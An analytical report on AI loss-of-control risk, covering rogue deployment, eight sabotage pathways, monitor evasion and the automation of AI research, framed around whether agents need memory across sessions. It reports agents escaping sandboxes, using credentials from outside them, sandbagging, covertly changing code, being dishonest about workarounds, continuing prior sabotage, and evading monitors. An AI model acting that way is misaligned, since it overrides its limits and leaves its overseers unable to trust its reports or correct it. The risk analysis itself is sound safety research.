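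METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A better notes file might help an agent remember its opponents' past actions, but it would not necessarily make the agent good at predicting what they will do.

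Part of the evidence on motive comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and also acted deceptively. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some incidents were almost as severe as the actions needed to start a minimal rogue deployment, but creating one that could survive a high-priority shutdown effort appeared "well beyond" the abilities METR had observed.

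The collection is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. METR picked 18 of them from its own tests because they were interesting. Anthropic's published reports on its models supplied 21, a number that may mostly reflect how much Anthropic publishes. METR also cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

In nearly all of this evidence, the agents broke rules in order to finish a task or appear to finish it. METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that escaped a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites rather than hiding it. If an agent escapes only to finish its task, a later session has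 no reason to continue unless something passes on the task, such as a notes file or a scheduler with standing instructions. An accidental deployment could therefore keep running after the reason for it is gone, but it would probably not defend itself very hard.

The tendency to overstep also varies a great deal between models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain their actions. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. This large improvement between two closely related models came without any change in what they can remember. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude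 models, so its behaviour in real use is harder to predict. Even at a rate of 3.1%, 1,000 comparable sessions would be expected to produce about 31 cases, and a single success may be enough to start an unauthorised deployment.

### Anthropic's argument, and how it has aged

In its February report, Anthropic argued that threats based on autonomous replication and adaptation would need more long-term agency in software work than it had observed in Claude Opus 4.6. Stealing the weights would take a few highly suspicious actions. Running a self-sufficient operation afterwards without detection would take sustained work on complex tasks, which would probably be near or beyond the model's limits. Even if nobody tried to stop it, the escaped model might run out of money or shut down because of a technical error.

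Anthropic thought the route was especially difficult without a detailed plan shared between instances, and this part of the argument depends on memory. One instance is very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within a single context window. To involve other instances, it would have to pass the plan on through code, internal messages or a similar channel, in plain text that employees or automatic monitors may read. If a plan spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably come across it, and most routes to catastrophe take at least that long to become irreversible. The same applies to a long session, since anything that survives compaction is also in text.

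The argument had already weakened by April. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still places a self-sufficient outside operation near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. But Anthropic downgraded internal monitoring from a moderate to a weak protection against self-exfiltration, and it no longer listed the model's poor ability to fund itself as a protection. It also became less confident that the model would not start an unauthorised internal deployment, because the model might do so just to get around a permission or a usage limit. Anthropic still doubted that Mythos Preview could act coherently and covertly for several months.

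Models released since then can work alone for much longer. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range lasted 42.6 hours. Long-term agency, if it means carrying out one long technical job, is clearly no longer the barrier it was in February. But a month is about 17 times as long as that median run, and nobody on Zero Energy was trying to shut the agent out. These run lengths are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could keep an operation going against people determined to end it.

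The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face is a harder test of the claim about shared plans. The agents had no shared plan at first but developed one on their message boards, in notes that people could read. The first board still lasted from May until July, despite a warning from a monitoring tool. This undermines the assumption that plain-text evidence will lead a company to respond within days, though it does not refute Anthropic's claim about its own systems, because it happened at a different company with different safeguards.

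The same incident fits METR's assessment of survival quite well. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines but did not run copies of themselves there. Taking the server offline ended the first board, and agents built another only after OpenAI resumed its tests. The agents kept coming back because OpenAI kept starting new ones. An agent that had to arrange its own restarts would have found it much harder to return.

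METR's finding about survival may not hold for the newest models. Its assessment ended in March, before GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2, and METR expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. At present, an unauthorised copy could plausibly last for hours or a few days without any cross-session memory. To survive for months against active defenders, a deployment would need at least good written memory, and probably also better judgement about opponents than METR observed.

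Learning in the weights could supply some of that judgement if experience of being hunted teaches things that are hard to write down. It could also make the agent harder to catch. In a separate exercise initiated by an Anthropic employee, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR notes that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Unlike a person, an agent with fixed weights has to write a plan down if a later session is to use it. An agent that learned in its weights would have less need to write plans down, although METR found that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, and monitors can read that reasoning too.

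## Sabotage of AI research

A model can do damage inside an AI company without escaping from it. Developers use their own models to write code, produce training data, run experiments and check other models. A model that deliberately did some of this work badly could corrupt its successors, or the evidence about whether they are safe. Anthropic is mainly concerned with sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. If the chance of catastrophe were 2%, such sabotage would raise it to 3% or more, even though the sabotage itself would hurt nobody.

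### Eight pathways

Anthropic's February 2026 report lists eight pathways. In diffuse sandbagging, a model performs slightly below its ability on many pieces of safety research. In targeted sabotage, it spoils a few important experiments or systems. A model could also leave security flaws in code for later models to exploit, or tamper with those models' training data. The previous section covered the fifth and sixth pathways, the escape and the unmonitored internal job. In the last two, a model could sabotage research at another large AI developer or distort the information that reaches decision-makers in a major government.

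The company rates each pathway by frequency (how often the model would have to misbehave to cause the outcome) and complexity (how difficult the hardest single action would be). The last column of the table shows the result of the removal test for each pathway.

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Cross-session memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | None |
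| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | None for a single act |
| Security flaws left for later models | Low | High | None, because the code persists |
| Tampering with later models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | None if the weights supply a consistent aim, otherwise shared memory |
| Escape and independent operation | Low | High | None to start, written memory to last |
| Lasting unmonitored internal job | Moderate | High | None to start, written memory to last |
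| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | As in the first four rows |
| Sabotage of government decisions | High | Moderate | None for a steady bias, written memory for a strategy that adapts |

Both measures affect how likely a model is to be caught. A model that misbehaves often should show a consistent tendency in tests, and a model that attempts something difficult will probably make a visible mistake. None of the seven pathways with definite ratings is low on both measures, which would be the worst combination for a defender. But neither measure indicates whether a pathway requires memory across sessions. Diffuse sandbagging requires the most frequent misbehaviour, yet no instance needs to know what any other has done.

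In April, Anthropic assessed only the first six pathways for Claude Mythos Preview, because few people outside the company could use the model. The August report again covered all eight.

### Sabotage with nothing to remember

A tendency to sandbag would be in the model's weights, so every session would start with it. If a model handled 2,000 safety tasks in a year and deliberately spoiled 5% of them, about 100 would go wrong, whether or not any instance had a record of what the others did. Anthropic estimated in February that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all the critical work. It expected this protection to weaken as models took on more of the research.

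Monitoring gives little protection against sandbagging. When the opportunity is obvious, a model may not need to reason about it, and then its written reasoning contains nothing to detect. Anthropic relies more on its tests, which have shown no tendency to sandbag, and on its researchers' close attention to the quality of Claude's work. It rated the absence of this tendency as strong protection in February but only moderate in April, when it noted that low-level sandbagging can look like innocent error.

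A single act of targeted sabotage also doesn't require memory across sessions, because the agent can access the code or experiment during the session. The agent would have to work out which result matters most and whether anyone would check it. Notes from earlier sessions might help, but the company's documents might too. Anthropic's main reassurance is that it tries not to rely heavily on any one experiment and could reverse most of the harm if it found the problem reasonably soon.

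Flawed code can remain in a shared codebase after the session that produced it ends. A later model could find the flaw by reading the code, without a note from the model that wrote it. The flaw can therefore pass information to a later session as well as cause harm. Because removing the flaw would remove the harm itself, the removal test counts it as part of the outside world rather than as memory.

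Training data is a harder case because changing a successor's goals would take more data than one session can produce. Many sessions would have to distort the data in the same direction, which they could do without shared memory if the model's weights gave them all the same aim. If the harmful aim appeared in only one unusual session, that session would have to influence the others, for example through instructions in a widely used tool. Once the developer trained on the data, the change would last in the successor's weights, and neither model would need to learn while in use.

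A model could also sabotage government decisions through a steady bias, which needs no memory. But Anthropic expects that a model would have to choose strategically what to show officials over many interactions. To adapt its choices to what officials had already seen, the model would need some record of that, which could be its own notes or the government's files.

### Working out the same plan again

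A coordinated plan is different because separate sessions have to do separate parts of it. The agents could read the plan in shared memory, or each could work it out again from the same weights. Two copies of a chess program will choose the same move in the same position without communicating, and in principle two instances of a language model could similarly arrive at the same plan. An instance could not determine which parts were already finished by working out the plan again, but it might be able to determine that from the state of the code or the experiments.

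In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably too weak at hidden reasoning to keep working out a complex plan "frequently and consistently" without being easily detected. Claude normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, and monitors can read that text. Any reasoning it doesn't write out has to happen inside the computations that produce each token, where there is little room for one step to build on another. Anthropic thought the same limit probably applied when instances share a user's session through memory, compaction or helper agents, because they would have difficulty passing a complex plan along in a hidden code.

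In the SHADE-Arena test, a model gets an ordinary task along with instructions to complete a second one without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could write out its reasoning where the monitor could read it, and 16% of the time when it could not reason in writing. At 18%, it would succeed five times in a row only about once in 5,300 tries, if the attempts were independent. In another test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so the original wording probably carried no hidden information, at least in mathematics.

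The argument covers only complex plans, and the diffuse sandbagging described above requires no plan. METR (2025) had already raised a related objection in its review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4. METR thought the model could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. If a harmful response is instinctive, an instance doesn't have to work it out again. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and did not expect significant sabotage risk as a result.

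Anthropic's April report weakened the February argument in two ways. On SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the second task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models had almost never managed it. Anthropic had also supported its February case by saying that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look a particular way. In April it disclosed that, because of a technical error, the code that calculates rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6. Training a model this way could teach it to keep certain things out of its reasoning, and Anthropic did not know how much it had done so.

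The February argument would not apply to a model that learned by updating its weights as it worked, because the model might keep a plan without working it out again or writing it down.

### One act or several

By April, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be able to do every task in the pathways if it had enough computing power, no monitoring, and the chance to retry after failing. Anthropic therefore relied more on the probability of catching the model, which it supported partly with a short argument about separate decisions.

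Suppose Mythos Preview has n good opportunities for sabotage and acts on each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one act is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1).

This is highest when p = 1/n, which gives

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

At the rate of sabotage that makes a single act most likely, the chance of exactly one act is 44% with three opportunities and falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of opportunities grows. No acts or several is therefore the more likely outcome. There is no harm if the AI never acts, and monitors have more chances to catch it if it acts several times.

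The formula in Anthropic's footnote appears to be missing a "1 −". It gives (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) as the probability of no acts or several, but that is the probability of exactly one. The percentages next to it, more than 55% for n = 3 and about 63% for large n, match the corrected formula. Giving separate probabilities for no acts and for several makes it clearer how much the argument establishes.

| Opportunities (n), with p = 1/n | No acts | Exactly one | Two or more |
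|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

Much of the reassurance comes from cases in which the model commits no sabotage, which is the most likely result when p is well below 1/n. Anthropic also makes a stronger claim, that the model would probably act several times if it acted at all. The formula does not support this at p = 1/n. With 100 opportunities and a 1% chance of acting on each, the model acts at least once in 63% of cases, and in more than half of those it acts exactly once. The claim does hold at higher rates. With a 5% chance per opportunity, the model would act at least twice in about 96% of cases.

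The argument also depends on the instances having no shared record of what they have done. If one instance could learn that another had already acted, its decision would no longer be independent, and a group could in principle settle on a single act. Shared memory could therefore remove the statistical protection even if it made no instance more capable. But the record would itself be evidence, which monitors might find before any sabotage took place. Anthropic makes an exception for a first act that changes the weights or instructions of later instances, because such a change would also link their decisions.

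Decisions in separate runs can also be linked without a record. For example, the same exercise led four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 to attack the same company. A common trigger like this tends to produce either many acts or none, which makes detection easier.

How much several acts help also depends on the monitors. Anthropic took five transcripts from an internal exercise and hid them in a day's normal traffic, and its system flagged four of them to a researcher. If the system caught 80% of acts and its misses were independent, it would catch at least one of two acts 96% of the time, but five transcripts are a very small sample. When the METR researcher mentioned in the previous section tested the main monitor, it caught almost none of the attacks that used the researcher's best strategy. If an AI exploited a weakness like that, the monitor could miss ten acts as easily as one. Anthropic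 thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find such weaknesses, because the model didn't identify them when asked and would have no feedback to learn from.

### What models have done

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four kinds of misconduct by leading models working as agents in high-stakes simulations: covertly changing code, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later, helping users commit fraud, and coaching whistleblowers. The mislabelling is close to the pathway about training data. These cases show that some current models will covertly sabotage work in some circumstances, but simulations designed to explore such behaviour can't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

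Anthropic's monitoring of real internal use gives a better idea of frequency. Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions to get around a technical obstacle, and usually did so openly. The monitoring system found the model being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million responses. At that rate, 100 million responses would still contain up to 200 cases. Anthropic found no sign that these cases served a hidden goal, and attributes them to the model trying hard to finish its task. It can't rule out that such a workaround might, for instance, leave a permanent security weakness.

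An outside partner tested whether an early version of Mythos Preview would continue sabotage already under way. The partner placed the model partway through an AI research project whose earlier steps had undermined the work in small ways. The model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to keep undermining the work. The earlier steps were only text in the context window, so a record of past sabotage may lead a model to continue sabotage it would not have started. The setup was artificial, but an agent that resumes work from another session's notes is in a similar position.

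### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the overall risk from its models' misaligned actions five times. The first rating is in its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), and the June rating is in the document it published with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
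| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

The June document's summary first gave the rating as "low", and Anthropic corrected it on 25 June to match the main text. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating in August because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. The "Model 2" in the title is a somewhat stronger model that Anthropic uses internally.

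The August report divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The risk from each part is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Many of the later claims depend on this one, because a lack of observed sabotage is reassuring only if Anthropic would have detected any that occurred.

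Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks its evidence would probably still support a risk rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment deliberately built into a model as low, which Mowshowitz notes is enough to rule out an overall rating of "very low". The new rating therefore reflects reduced confidence in the assessment more than any discovery of sabotage. Anthropic does not attach probabilities to the labels, so readers cannot tell how much the risk has risen.

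METR agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings in its first two reviews but had doubts about the reasoning. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) said that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments, and that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such public use is good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour but weaker evidence against rare sabotage inside an AI company. Anthropic also had no monitoring aimed at sabotage among its outside users.

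A later discovery makes the absence of known incidents even less reassuring. One of the four break-ins by Claude models described earlier involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), it took place in January, before METR's review, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

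METR's third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it can test the report's reasoning but not its evidence. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

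### Would Anthropic notice?

thezvi would call the risk "medium" and doubts that Anthropic would notice sabotage. His main evidence is that Claude models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it looked back through the records. A letter to the company published by Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress says that this review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

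One reply is that the automated monitoring of internal work did not cover the tests in which the break-ins happened. Anthropic said in April that this monitoring did not cover most tests. On this view, the problem was a gap in coverage, which is easier to fix than a monitor that reads a transcript and misses the danger. A second reply is that Anthropic later did a wider search of its transcripts and found nothing else as severe. But that search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed sabotage that stayed inside the company's systems. Anthropic has since acknowledged a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also plans an independent review by METR.

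Thezvi also objects to the argument that a saboteur would get caught at least once, since detection helps only if staff recognise what they have found. Claude models already sometimes overstep their instructions, and Anthropic tolerates some of this, so staff might mistake an early sign of something worse for more of this behaviour. Anthropic partly concedes this in its April report, writing that investigations may not reliably catch subtle misalignment when the evidence is ambiguous.

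thezvi also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are enough. Showing that eight foreseen dangers are under control says little about an unforeseen one, particularly if the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. He points to OpenAI's message boards, where agents corrupted part of the training process without setting out to do so. Anthropic's claim is narrower than it may sound, because it also counts other pathways that the same safeguards would address. That would cover an accident that monitors can recognise, but not one that nobody thought to look for.

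The remaining dispute is about context-dependent misalignment, harmful behaviour that appears only in particular situations. Anthropic treats it as less severe than misalignment that appears everywhere, partly because the situations that trigger it may seldom offer a good chance to do damage. Such an agent would also find it hard to carry out a long plan, because the same trigger would have to keep appearing or the first affected session would have to control what later sessions read. thezvi replies that the trigger could be the opportunity itself, such as a situation in which the model has much to gain. Anthropic accepts that triggers and opportunities may be correlated, and relies on monitoring real internal work, which probably includes such opportunities.

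That reply holds only to the extent that future work resembles past work. Anthropic says most of the remaining risk of undetected context-dependent misalignment comes from changes in how it uses its models, such as a new scaffold that brings out behaviour nobody has seen before. A new memory system would be such a change. In one exercise, Anthropic's audit missed a test model whose bad behaviour depended on a memory file, although its monitoring did detect the behaviour.

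## Whether runaway automation of AI research needs learning on the job

Runaway automation of AI research could be dangerous even if every model did its share honestly and well, because each new model would speed up work on the next. In its February report, Anthropic worries about three outcomes. An authoritarian government with a self-reinforcing lead in AI could turn it into a lead in weapons and surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could exploit technology they had helped to develop. Very fast progress could bring many other risks before anyone was ready for them. Only the second outcome requires a model to misbehave. Anthropic's best guess is that automated research is the threat most likely to transform the world, although its staff have not agreed on a probability.

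Senior scientists at AI companies share the concern. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid letting AI systems build better AI systems (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

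### How much of the work people could keep

thezvi quotes Anthropic's August report on how fast the most acute version would be. Within a year, AI would improve by as much as if developers had multiplied their computing power by a factor of between 10³ and 10¹⁰. Suppose, as a round number for illustration, that ordinary progress is worth a factor of ten a year. The range then corresponds to three to ten ordinary years of progress in one. Anthropic's formal threshold is much lower, at a doubling of the usual pace because of automation, and the company treats it as an early warning.

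The speed-up depends heavily on how much of the work still needs a person. Let h be the share of research time that goes on work only people can do, and suppose AI does the rest s times as fast. If the two kinds of work have to alternate, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

| Share that only people can do | Speed-up if AI does the rest ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
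|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI works ten times as fast as people, progress doubles even when people still do 44% of the work. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require people's share to fall to 10% or less, even if AI did its share instantly. A laboratory could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold without replacing its experienced researchers, but it probably couldn't reach the extreme end of the range. The formula doesn't include the supply of computing power, which also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run.

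Memory matters to this threat because it may determine how little of the research humans still need to do. The removal test gives different results for research tasks that take a few hours, projects that take a week or more, and choices that draw on years of experience.

### Tasks of a few hours

A short research task needs no cross-session memory, because the agent can read the code, do the work and report back in one session. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, without human intervention, the company's agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to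 delegate, since the mix of tasks changed.

Success also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but a 75% failure rate on inference code, which serves finished models to users. A lack of memory is unlikely to explain a gap that large, unless inference code depends much more than monitoring does on facts that the agents can't find in the codebase.

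Agents seem to fail more because they can't do certain tasks than because they gradually lose track. If they made mistakes or lost track at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the October rate of 46% would fall to 21% and the March rate of 23% to 5%. The actual rates for the longer tasks were 35% and 13%, though this could also be because researchers picked longer tasks that suited the agents.

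Agents can also run small research projects from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks. The agent gets 12 hours and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for data and computing power, and must deliver a working model. Stronger agents reliably turned larger budgets into better models. In 28% of runs, agents added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a new one from scratch.

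### Projects of a week or more

In theory, written memory is enough for a week-long project. Such a project usually needs a record of earlier work, which a notes file or a person can keep. It may not need a record at all, because "a week" refers to how long the work would take a human, and an agent that can work for 15 hours at a stretch might finish in one session.

In early 2026, people still found agents unready for such projects. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, with better scaffolding and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought this more likely than not. The main gaps they named were that the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also said it lacked taste, awareness of what was happening across large codebases, and the ability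 to revise a plan when new information arrived. Even so, their median estimate was that it had raised their productivity by 100%.

Opus 4.6 did better on Anthropic's automated tests. It scored near the maximum on most tasks in one set of research problems, and scored 0.613 on another, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic nonetheless rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agrees with that rating but finds the evidence in Anthropic's report too weak to establish it. METR based its agreement partly on its own later tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

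Better notes might close some of these gaps, but probably not all. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that quality problems accumulate when agents repeatedly extend the same software. The agents can read the existing program at every stage, so missing state can't be the whole explanation, although they may lose the reasons for earlier design choices.

People also fill the gaps during the work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Each intervention may have supplied a forgotten fact, a better decision or a correction, and OpenAI's figures don't show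 which.

### Judgement that takes years to build

The best argument that runaway automation needs learning on the job is that people become good researchers through practice. They propose experiments, write code, read criticism and see what fails, and over several years they form general ideas about which projects are worth the effort. AI agents have done far more work in total but are not as good at carrying research from an idea to a finished result.

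AI agents accumulate far more work experience than people do. According to The Rundown AI, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. At that rate, agents in a hypothetical laboratory with 500 researchers would complete 2,850 workdays every day, more than a person completes in ten years at 250 days a year. If agents could learn from experience as efficiently as people do, and share what they learned, we would expect them to have caught up by now.

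But the agents may have been practising the wrong skills. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, likewise found that people make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Agents have therefore had a lot of practice at coding but little at choosing research directions, so they may not have developed much taste in research.

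It is also hard to tell how far agents lag behind people in coming up with ideas. METR (2026) examined four records for fast model training that credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real improvements, but none was a deep idea or a breakthrough. METR cautions that this isn't strong evidence that agents have fewer deep ideas than people, because the sample is tiny and recent human records look similar. Interviewees at OpenAI credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later. They still complained about the agents' research judgement. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

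### The laboratory keeps the state

The opposing argument is that individual agents don't have to learn on the job, because the laboratory keeps what they discover. Suppose a company deleted every agent's notes but kept its staff, code, experimental results and documents. Work would slow down, but any better training method the agents had found would still be in the code, and the company would still use it to train the next model. The improvement would then last in the new model's weights.

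Retraining can also pass on skills that are hard to write down. A developer can train a new model on records of thousands of past projects, including which ones succeeded. This may achieve much the same thing as in-weight learning, but more slowly. Running many instances in parallel makes up for some of the delay. If a hundred agents try different ideas, only one has to succeed, as long as something records the result.

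Progress at Anthropic fits this account. By the company's index, Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development work in February and 26% in August. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. According to thezvi, many engineers were also beginning to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. As far as anyone has reported, these changes came from new models and better tools, not from agents whose weights changed as they worked.

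Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. The company thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. All three models would therefore probably score higher on the full set, and the selection puts Mythos Preview at a particular disadvantage. It is fairer to compare Model 2 with Mythos 5, which it beats by 12.5 points. Diagnosis is also only part of research, and a researcher deciding what to try next can't be sure that an answer exists, as it does for a historical problem that has been solved.

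The laboratory's memory is also limited, because new findings exist only as text and code until the next model is trained, and agents have to absorb them through the context window. The gap between models matters more as research accelerates. If a laboratory replaced its model every two months and research moved at ten times today's pace, the model would lack up to 20 months of progress, measured at today's pace, just before it was replaced. Learning on the job would therefore help most when research is accelerating rapidly, which is the scenario that worries people most. However, faster research might also speed up retraining, and frequent updates like Cursor's could shorten the gap without any agent learning as it works.

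People in AI laboratories currently set the priorities, remember why they abandoned a project and write much of the documentation. If agents took over those jobs too, the laboratory's records would become shared memory in the sense used here. A fully automated laboratory would therefore need at least written memory, whereas today's partly automated ones can rely on people for some of that memory. Whether agents in a fully automated laboratory would also need to learn by updating their weights depends on how much text can convey, which has long been disputed.

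### Signs that research is already speeding up

If AI research accelerates while agents still have fixed weights, a runaway can at least begin without learning on the job. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Rundown AI, METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The estimated rate is close to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, which the company said in August it had not reached. But METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and gains on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

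*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited from training models to reason at length a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way, and Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because they weren't good enough yet.

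OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show a much sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before it is trained to be an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse 13 of the company's models for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

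This doesn't mean that AI made OpenAI's researchers seven times as productive. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the obvious explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep decline should level off as this backlog runs out, whereas compounding automation should keep it going or make it steeper. Results from several more models would help distinguish the two explanations. Loss is also a poor measure of research judgement, since, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

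These trends make it plausible that agents that don't retain what they learn between sessions have already sped up AI research, perhaps considerably. They don't show whether the speedup could continue once most of the remaining work is choosing what to investigate.

### Memory, judgement or reliability

An agent has a memory problem if it lacks information that an earlier session had. It has a judgement problem if it has the information and still makes a poor choice. It has a reliability problem if it can do the task but doesn't succeed every time. Anthropic's survey and OpenAI's task figures appear to include all three kinds of problem.

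| Gap | Most likely cause | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the organisation's priorities | Memory | A thorough written briefing closes the gap |
| Losing track of a large codebase | Memory, or a limited context window | Better search or a longer window closes it |
| Failing to revise a plan | Judgement | The failure persists when the new information is in plain view |
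| Lack of taste | Judgement | The agent chooses poor experiments even with complete records |
| Low success on inference code | Reliability or missing skill | Repeated attempts succeed if the problem is reliability |

On balance, poor judgement and lack of skill look like bigger obstacles than limited memory. The problems staff reported with taste and revising plans would remain even if an agent forgot nothing, and success rates doubled between March and October without any reported breakthrough in memory. This is an inference from surveys and averages, because nobody has published a direct comparison on real research projects.

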